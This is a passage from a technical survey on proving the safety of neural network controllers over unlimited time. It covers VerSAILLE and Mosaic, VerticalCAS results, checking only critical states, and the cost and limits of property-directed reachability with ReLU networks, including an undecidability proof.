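VerSAILLE starts from a proof in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that contain differential equations. The proof shows that if the state is in the invariant I and the controller chooses any input from the envelope, the plant stays safe until the next reading and is then still in I. A program converts the envelope into a formula that tells, for any state and any input, whether the envelope permits that input. The only remaining question is

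Is there a state x in I for which the envelope does not permit N(x)?

If there is no such state, the network always makes a choice that the proof covers, so the system is safe for unlimited time. The verifier can check this without the plant's differential equation, because the earlier proof has already accounted for the equation's effects.

In the braking example, I contains the states with a gap larger than v²/10, and the envelope permits every acceleration that keeps the state in I. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second and a gap of 16 metres, the verifier has to show that the network's output is below about −1.72. It has to show a similar bound for every other state in I, except those where the envelope permits every input.

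The formula here contains squares, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed a second method, Mosaic, which encloses each curved boundary between straight ones and gives the resulting linear problem to an existing verifier. If the verifier finds a forbidden output, either the network or the approximation may be the cause. Around the input that produced this output, a ReLU network is an affine function, so Mosaic can replace the network with one linear formula and use an SMT solver to check the exact condition. The only variables in this check are the network's inputs, and there are usually only a few.

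Mosaic also limits the number of cases. The condition for collision avoidance combines up to 112 separate inequalities, and simply expanding it could produce 39 trillion queries. Mosaic groups the cases by their input region and needs about 19,000 queries.

### Experiments with VerSAILLE

For a cruise-control system similar to the braking example, Mosaic took 47 to 300 seconds to either prove the network safe or list all the regions with forbidden outputs. This model assumes that the car ahead drives at a constant speed, so the guarantee does not extend to the competition benchmark, where that car brakes.

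The main experiment used the networks in VerticalCAS, the system that advises pilots to climb or descend. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 ReLU neurons, and the previous advice determines which network the system uses. While the competition checks a few encounters for a limited time, Teuber and colleagues covered relative heights up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds up to 100 feet per second and 6 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, with the other aircraft in level flight. They took the envelope and the invariant from an existing safety proof.

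| Previous advice | Result | Total time | Regions with forbidden advice | Time to find the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | none | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | none | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 | 0.04 h |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 | 0.08 h |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 | 0.97 h |
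| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 | 0.36 h |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 | 1.39 h |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 | 0.53 h |

In one of the unsafe cases, the system tells the pilot to climb and then reverses its advice, which brings the two aircraft dangerously close six seconds later. The region counts do not measure how likely such cases are, because regions can vary greatly in size.

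Like earlier work on the system, the two positive results leave out cases in which the network gives no warning. They also do not show that the whole system is safe, because the advice can change during a flight. The researchers found violations even for these two networks when the other aircraft was climbing or descending.

One of the proofs, the one for "do not climb", needed the exact check because the linear approximation alone produced false alarms that only the SMT solver could rule out.

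### Checking only the critical states

In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues explicitly limit the check to states where the choice of action matters. In their simplified model, two aircraft fly towards each other at equal horizontal speed. One of them, the intruder, tries to cause a collision. A neural network controls the vertical acceleration of the other, which can accelerate slightly harder than the intruder.

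The states fall into three classes, much as in the table for the braking example. In a safeable state, the aircraft can still escape after the next step, whatever it does now. In a critical state, it can still escape only if it acts correctly now, and in an unsafe state, no action guarantees an escape. The safeable and critical states together form an inductive invariant if the network chooses a correct action in every critical state.

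The network has four inputs and two hidden layers of 16 neurons. The hidden neurons use HardTanh, which leaves values between −1 and 1 unchanged and sets values outside that range to the nearer limit. Like ReLU, HardTanh is piecewise linear, so an SMT solver can represent it exactly. The researchers divided the space of relative altitude, relative vertical speed and time to a possible collision into 23.2 million cubes. Only 185,000 of these, or 0.8%, were critical. For each critical cube, the solver checked whether the network's acceleration always stayed within the safe limits.

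It did so in only 21,400 critical cubes, about 12%. In more than 90% of the others, the solver found a state with a wrong action. Some of these actions may be safe, because each cube had a constant limit that had to be strict enough for every state inside. Still, the network evidently had not learned what to do in most situations where its choice mattered.

Only 9.9% of randomly sampled scenarios entered a critical cube, so most random simulation runs would test the network in states where it cannot make a fatal mistake. Restricting the check to critical states made the verification about 125 times smaller and focused it on the decisions that tests are most likely to miss.

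### Safe controllers that fail the check

A network that never causes a violation can also fail the check against a supplied envelope. Suppose the envelope's designer assumed a maximum braking rate of 4 metres per second squared, but the car can brake at 5. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the envelope then requires a gap of more than 12.5 metres. A network that starts braking fully at 12 metres fails the check, even though the car would stop closing the gap after 10 metres.

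A network can fail verification even if the envelope is as large as possible. Suppose it always starts braking early and never comes within 20 metres at that speed, but would hold its speed if it were 16 metres away. The verifier reports this state because it belongs to the invariant, although no run reaches it. Completing the proof requires a smaller invariant that excludes the state, which means searching for a lemma about this particular network. Similarly, refinement could prove the water tank safe only by separating the faulty level from the reachable ones.

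Searching for an invariant can exploit how a particular network behaves and needs no expert knowledge of the plant. However, the search has to start again for every network and, with predicate abstraction, for every new set of initial states. It has also worked only on small systems so far. Vinzent and colleagues tried to verify 27 policies that act on bounded whole numbers, and seven were too hard. An envelope requires expert knowledge and a separate proof, but the same proof applies to every network that controls the plant, and the remaining check has handled 270 neurons with continuous states.

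One compromise is to train a second network to describe the invariant. This network computes a barrier function, which assigns a number to every state so that the states with, say, a negative number form the invariant. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, cite work from 2024 and 2025 on checking such functions and conclude that this approach shifts the verification problem to the learned function, which a verifier must now prove correct. Teuber and colleagues report that comparable methods for unlimited time had not handled networks with more than 30 neurons.

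Another compromise is to verify a simpler controller. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that network verifiers were ineffective for unlimited time when the plant was complex. It therefore generates a simple program that imitates the network and proves that program safe. The network still controls the plant, but the program takes over when necessary. This guarantees that the combination is safe without showing that the network is safe on its own.

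A proof also requires a controller that is safe for unlimited time, and few such controllers are available to test. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship in changing wind. It performed very well on average, but their analysis showed that unlikely gusts could make it fail in large parts of the state space. They name the shortage of suitable networks as the main obstacle to further case studies.

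## What a neural controller does to the full property-directed algorithm

PDR would search for an invariant itself, without an engineer's envelope or a fixed list of predicates. In principle it can do this for a neural controller too, since GPDR only needs a way to answer questions about a single step. For a plant x′ = f(x, u) with the control input u = N(x), the central question becomes:

Is there a state x in Fᵢ₋₁, outside s, for which f(x, N(x)) lies in s?

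Here s is the state or set of states that the algorithm is trying to exclude from frame Fᵢ. If no such x exists and s contains no initial state, the system cannot enter s within i steps. Almost every operation of PDR makes a version of this query.

| Operation | Question for the solver |
|---|---|
| Find a bad state | Does a state in the last frame step to an unsafe state? |
| Discharge an obligation | Does a state in Fᵢ₋₁, outside s, step into s? |
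| Generalise | The same question for a larger s |
| Push a lemma forward | Does a state in Fᵢ step to a state that violates the lemma? |
| Compare two frames | No question about the network |

Each question contains only one copy of the network. The difficulties are how much computation each question takes, how many questions there are, and what the algorithm can do with the answers.

### The cost of one question

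Deciding whether a ReLU network maps some point of one polyhedron into another is NP-complete, even without a plant. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) credit Guy Katz and colleagues with this result and Sälzer and Lange with later repairs to the proof. All known algorithms for such problems can take time exponential in the number of neurons.

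In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Zhou and Tripakis (2023) measured the computation needed to answer a closely related question. In their example, a network moves an object through a two-dimensional maze, with x′ = x + 0.1a and y′ = y + 0.1b, where a and b are the network's outputs. They supplied a box as a candidate invariant and asked whether any state inside it has a successor outside it.

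The first version used Z3, a general SMT solver, to analyze the network and the plant together. A later version uses AutoLIRPA, a tool for linear bound propagation, to bound the network's outputs over a box of states. Z3 then checks only whether the plant can leave the candidate from that box with outputs in that range. If the result is inconclusive, the program halves the box in both dimensions and repeats the analysis on the four pieces.

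| Neurons | Z3 alone | Divided question | Boxes analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 32 | 52 s | 0.73 s | 49 |
| 2 × 48 | 410 s | 0.52 s | 41 |
| 2 × 56 | 1,204 s | 0.42 s | 33 |
| 2 × 64 | over 1 hour | 0.76 s | 61 |
| 2 × 128 | over 1 hour | 2.21 s | 160 |
| 2 × 512 | over 1 hour | 3.04 s | 241 |
| 2 × 1,024 | over 1 hour | 1.94 s | 153 |

The divided question takes about 0.013 seconds per box for every network in the table, so the total time depends almost entirely on the number of boxes. That number could rise steeply with more state variables, since halving a box in every dimension produces 4,096 smaller boxes when there are twelve variables.

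The method works because it keeps each output range together with the box it belongs to. Zhou and Tripakis illustrate this with a counter that should run from 0 to 3 and then return to 0. The network outputs 1 to reset the counter at 3, and −1 to let it continue at 0, 1 and 2. If the program records only that the output is 1 or −1, the counter appears able to continue from 3 to 4.

These times are short for a single proof but long for PDR, which made about 750,000 queries on one circuit in Bradley's tests. That many queries would take more than three and a half days at 0.42 seconds each, and about 15 months at 52 seconds each. A control loop may need far fewer queries than a circuit, since the three-variable system needed only one lemma, but each query has to achieve much more.

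PDR's frames also have awkward shapes for a network verifier, which is better suited to a single box like the maze candidate. A frame is the safe set minus what the lemmas exclude. If a lemma removes a small box from the middle of a larger one, covering the rest can take two boxes per variable, or 24 for a system with twelve variables. The next lemma may cut each of these again. A lemma such as y ≤ 10 leaves a single box, so broad lemmas make later questions take less computation as well as bringing the proof closer.

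Another reason new frames are slow to process is that PDR's first queries about each one cover the whole safe set. As in predicate abstraction, queries that cover a large region of network inputs are slow.

### From a bad state to its predecessors

If the answer is yes, the solver returns a state x that steps into s, and x becomes the next obligation. Efficient implementations for circuits first enlarge x by dropping bits that do not affect the step. A similar enlargement is possible with a ReLU network, because x fixes which neurons are on and off, and with that pattern fixed the network is an affine function. If the plant is linear, the states with the same pattern that step into s form a polyhedron, which a program can write down without another search.

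This polyhedron is only one piece of the preimage, but such an under-approximation suits an obligation because every state in the polyhedron leads to s. The earlier versions of IC3 for linear arithmetic that Cimatti and colleagues describe also under-approximate the predecessors.

Interpolation can extend the region beyond one pattern. In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) start from one input that a network assigns to a class. The statement "the input is this point, and the network assigns it to another class" has no solution. Their program uses the solver's proof of this to derive a surrounding region in which the class is guaranteed to stay the same. With "assigned to this class" replaced by "steps into s", the same calculation would enlarge an obligation.

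For a network with 13 inputs and 50 hidden neurons that predicts the risk of a heart attack, interpolation took one solver call and 0.04 seconds per point. Another method, which grows a box by relaxing one input after another, took about 40 calls and 0.53 seconds. The two methods produced regions of different shapes, and in general neither region contained the other. For an image network with 784 inputs and 200 hidden neurons, interpolation took about ten seconds.

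These calculations are quick because the starting point determines all the inputs, and therefore the state of every neuron. A query about a whole frame has no fixed starting point, so it could take much longer.

For a plant in continuous time, even finding one predecessor is harder. The backward simulation in HGPDR's prototype would need the control input, which depends on the unknown state at the start of the control step. The program therefore has to search for a starting state and a control input that are consistent with each other.

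### Growing an excluded region around a point

If the answer is no, PDR tries to exclude other states along with s. To do this when the variables are real-valued, a program can write s as a list of inequalities and then drop or loosen them, since s has no bits to drop.

As an example, take the one-neuron loop from the earlier sections and let the state also record the previous value of x:

x′ = x − ½·ReLU(x + 1),  y′ = x.

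Suppose the frame contains every state with x between −2 and 2, and the initial states have x between −2 and −1 and y = 0. The algorithm has to exclude the state x = 0, y = −1. This state has no predecessor, because y = −1 means that x was previously −1, and the loop keeps x at −1 from there.

1. **Drop inequalities.** The program writes the point as x ≥ 0, x ≤ 0, y ≥ −1 and y ≤ −1. The solver's proof uses only x ≥ 0 and y ≤ −1, so the program can drop the other two. The part of the question that the proof needs is an unsatisfiable core.
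2. **Loosen the limits.** If the program starts with y, it can raise the limit to just below 1, since x reaches 0 or more only from values of at least 1. The excluded region is then x ≥ 0, y < 1. If it starts with x instead, it can lower that limit to just above −1, which gives x > −1, y ≤ −1. Neither box can grow any further, and neither contains the other.
3. **Use a linear bound.** For x between −2 and 2, linear bound propagation gives x′ ≤ ½x − ½. Since y′ = x, every successor satisfies x ≤ ½y − ½, and so do the initial states. This single lemma excludes the original point and both boxes.

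Loosening one limit by repeated halving takes about ten questions to find it to within a thousandth of its range, so a state with 12 variables and 24 limits could require about 240 questions for one lemma. The linear bound needs only one pass through the network, and it represents a relation between the two variables that no box can.

It was easy to find here because the state records the previous value. In most systems, the program would have to choose a direction, bound the corresponding expression over the frame and check whether the bound excludes the point, and a poorly chosen direction would exclude too little.

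With interpolants, the direction comes automatically from the solver's proof. But the proof may treat many combinations of on and off neurons separately, so the resulting formula can be very long. In the tests by Labbaf and colleagues, one interpolation method produced an average of 67,331 inequalities per point for the image network, while others produced 209. For the heart-attack network, exhaustive minimisation reduced one set of formulas from 51 inequalities to about four on average, but raised the time from 0.04 to 17 seconds. Minimisation did not finish within the two-hour limit for the whole dataset on the image network or a third network, which estimates obesity levels.

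### Predecessors that do not exist

Many network verifiers save time by over-approximating the network. If they find no step into s, PDR can safely use that answer, but a step they find may be spurious.

In the one-neuron loop, suppose the algorithm wants to exclude x = −0.1, y = 1. The linear bounds over the frame are

0.625x − 0.75 ≤ x′ ≤ 0.5x − 0.5.

At x = 1 they allow any x′ between −0.125 and 0, so the solver reports x = 1 as a predecessor, although its real successor has x′ = 0 exactly. If PDR accepts this answer, it creates an obligation that no real run produces. At best, it wastes time excluding x = 1. If the system can reach x = 1, the obligation will eventually lead back to an initial state, and the algorithm will report a violation that does not exist.

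The check is simple for a plant in discrete time. The program runs the network once at x = 1, finds that the successor is not in s, and refines the approximation. In this example, splitting the neuron once is enough. When the neuron is on, as it is in the reported state, the loop is exactly x′ = ½x − ½, which gives 0 at x = 1. When the neuron is off, x is at most −1, so y = 1 is impossible.

Nonlinear plants make the check harder. In *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues (2015) used an SMT solver called iSAT3 to analyse a network that balances a pole on a cart. iSAT3 works with intervals and handles functions such as cosine and exponential. It sometimes returns a small box as a "candidate solution". Each constraint has a solution somewhere in the box, but possibly no single point satisfies them all.

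PDR could rigorously simulate a point from the box, but if that point does not reach the target states, the box may still contain a predecessor. Discarding the box could therefore make the proof unsound, while keeping all of it as an obligation may make PDR spend time on states that never lead to a violation. Splitting the box and repeating the query is safe, but it may never settle a case that lies exactly on a boundary.

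The same experiment suggests how to limit the work. Scheibler and colleagues first translated every intermediate calculation into constraints, and the plant alone needed over 400 constraints for a single 20-millisecond step. They then gave the solver special routines for the network and the plant, so that it dealt with only the four state variables and the control force at each step. This reduced memory use and computing time considerably, but the analysis still covered only short runs.

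### What a solver can keep between questions

PDR makes a long series of similar queries about the same network, so reusing earlier work would help. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis et al., 2026) does this for the network verifier Marabou. When Marabou proves that a combination of on and off neurons cannot occur in a solution, it records the combination as a conflict. The conflict stays valid for a later query if the network is the same and the sets of allowed inputs and target outputs have gained no points.

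Some of PDR's queries meet this condition. Adding lemmas only removes states from a frame, so old conflicts remain valid when PDR repeats a query about the same s. Lower frames are subsets of higher ones, so a conflict found for a higher frame also holds for a lower one with the same s.

Generalisation enlarges the target region, so conflicts found for a smaller region may not hold for the larger one. Conflicts from a failed attempt on a larger region can still help with a smaller one. Elsaleh and colleagues reuse conflicts only from larger regions when they search for the largest safe region around an input. But PDR also requires the starting state x to lie outside s. Shrinking s allows more starting states, so the solver must not reuse a conflict that depended on this requirement.

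Facts that do not depend on the target are the most useful. If one neuron computes ReLU(x + 1) and another computes ReLU(x − 1), the second can never be on while the first is off, whatever the target is. If the safe set is bounded, a program can also compute each neuron's range over that set once and reuse it for every later query, since the set contains all the frames.

Reusing conflicts gives a moderate speedup. Elsaleh and colleagues tested it on 491 queries that arose while training a stability certificate for a docking spacecraft with four state variables, and the average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. In the search for safe regions around images, the average time fell from 316 to 234 seconds. Even the larger gain, about a factor of two, leaves these queries far slower than queries about a circuit.

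### Why no algorithm can always finish

Even with faster solvers and better lemmas, the algorithm could not settle every system. Schilling and Zimmermann prove that no algorithm can decide, for every ReLU network and plant, whether the loop ever reaches a given target set. This holds even if the plant simply returns the control input as the next state. The problem is already undecidable for networks with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and integer weights, starting from a single initial state.

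The proof turns a two-counter machine, a simple model of a computer, into a control loop. The machine has a numbered list of instructions and two counters that hold whole numbers of any size. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it (unless it is already 0), or jump to another instruction if the counter is 0. The machine stops when it reaches the last instruction. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it ever stops.

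The state of the loop consists of three numbers: the current line p and the counters c₀ and c₁. For each line ℓ, the network computes a signal a that is 1 if p = ℓ and 0 otherwise. It can do this with ReLU functions, for example as

a = ReLU(h − 2·ReLU(h − 1)), with h = ReLU(p − ℓ + 1).

The signal switches on the instruction at that line. The updates below are one way to write the instructions for a counter c.

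| Instruction at line ℓ | New counter | New line |
|---|---|---|
| add 1 | c + a | p + a |
| subtract 1 | ReLU(c − a) | p + a |
| jump to line m if c = 0 | c | p + a + (m − ℓ − 1)·ReLU(a − c) |

If a = 0, nothing changes. The network computes all the instructions in parallel, adds the results and subtracts the surplus copies of the state. Only the active instruction has an effect, so one control step carries out one step of the machine. A longer program makes the network wider but not deeper.

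For example, suppose line 0 adds 1 to c₀, line 1 subtracts 1 from it, line 2 jumps back to line 0 if c₀ = 0, and line 3 stops. The loop moves from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0), then to (2, 0, 0) and back to (0, 0, 0). If the unsafe states are those with p = 3, this loop is safe. But a method that could decide safety for every loop of this kind could also decide whether any given two-counter machine stops, which is impossible.

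Schilling and Zimmermann also show that one wide hidden layer is enough if the state may have more variables. The loop then passes through the layer seven times for each step of the machine.

The problem is semi-decidable for plants that finite automata can describe, which means that a procedure will eventually find a violation if one exists but may run forever if the system is safe. The automata read real numbers as infinite strings of binary digits and check whether a given output corresponds to a given input. Earlier work built such an automaton for any ReLU network. Joining it to the plant's automaton gives one for a single control step, and joining k copies of that gives one for k steps. For k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the procedure checks whether any run leads from the initial set to the target. The method covers plants that switch between several linear modes, a class that can express adaptive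 cruise control.

The theorem implies that some safe loops with a ReLU network and a plant that returns its input have no inductive invariant made of finitely many linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". PDR with linear lemmas can never prove these loops safe, however well it generalises. If every safe loop of this kind had such an invariant, a program could list all the candidates with rational coefficients and check them one by one, while also searching for violations. One of the two searches would always succeed, so the problem would be decidable, which contradicts the theorem.

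The theorem does not rule out proofs of safety over a limited time. With a ReLU network and a linear plant, T control steps form one larger network with finitely many patterns of on and off neurons, so a program can in principle check every pattern. The theorem also does not apply to any particular trained controller. Zhou and Tripakis tested 18 maze loops, nine of them with random variation in the size of each move, and proved the candidate inductive for 17, which proves safety for unlimited time.

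The proof uses counters that can grow without limit, which a physical plant does not have, but bounding the values is not enough to make such problems decidable. Siegelmann and Sontag had already proved a similar result for recurrent networks whose neuron values stay between 0 and 1.

### What exists in 2026

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a complete PDR implementation for a continuous plant with a neural controller. The comparison table in Marzari and colleagues' 2026 survey of verification for learned policies contains no IC3 or PDR method, and nearly all the formal methods in it analyse one decision at a time. Recent research that combines PDR with neural networks mostly uses the network to guide the proof. For example, *Enhancing Word-Level Property Directed Reachability with LLM-Driven Semantic Guidance* (2026) uses a language model for this.

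In the closest published test, by Vinzent and colleagues, nuXmv's IC3 did not finish on any policy, even though the state variables were bounded integers. This is evidence against writing a network as ordinary constraints and giving it to an existing model checker. It is weaker evidence about how PDR would perform with a solver designed for networks, a combination nobody seems to have tried.

Another possible starting point is Spacer, a PDR-based program that comes with Z3. It solves constrained Horn clauses, which are logical rules such as "if x is reachable and x steps to x′, then x′ is reachable". A ReLU network with a linear plant can be written as such rules. However, Spacer would again send the questions to a general solver, and Z3 alone could not finish a single question about the maze when the network had two layers of 64 neurons.

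A more promising design would combine PDR's search with the divided question of Zhou and Tripakis. Their program already produces something close to a proof obligation. When it refutes the candidate, as it did for the maze network with two layers of 128 neurons, it returns a box of states whose successors all lie outside the candidate. Their program stops there, but PDR would check whether the system can reach that box and, if it cannot, look for a lemma to exclude it.

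Other parts could come from existing tools:

- For plants in continuous time, *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* offers a way to enclose one control step for many boxes at once on a graphics processor. This would suit questions that the program has to split.
- The backward sets of Akinwande and colleagues could limit where the solver looks for predecessors. They may contain states that never lead to a violation, so they cannot serve as obligations themselves.
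- Linear bounds and interpolants could supply lemmas, and Marabou's recorded conflicts could speed up repeated questions.

The search and the solver can come from different tools. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* keeps the search method of Vinzent and colleagues but replaces the network solver with Veritas, a tool for policies made of decision trees.

Generalisation is the hardest part to supply. The lemmas must be broad enough to keep the frames simple, yet still hold when the algorithm pushes them forward, and no existing tool has been shown to find such lemmas for a neural control loop. The maze would be a good first test because it has only two state variables, a solver can answer queries about it in seconds, and an inductive box is known to exist for most of the networks. Zhou and Tripakis supplied that box by hand and list the automatic search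 for candidates as future work.
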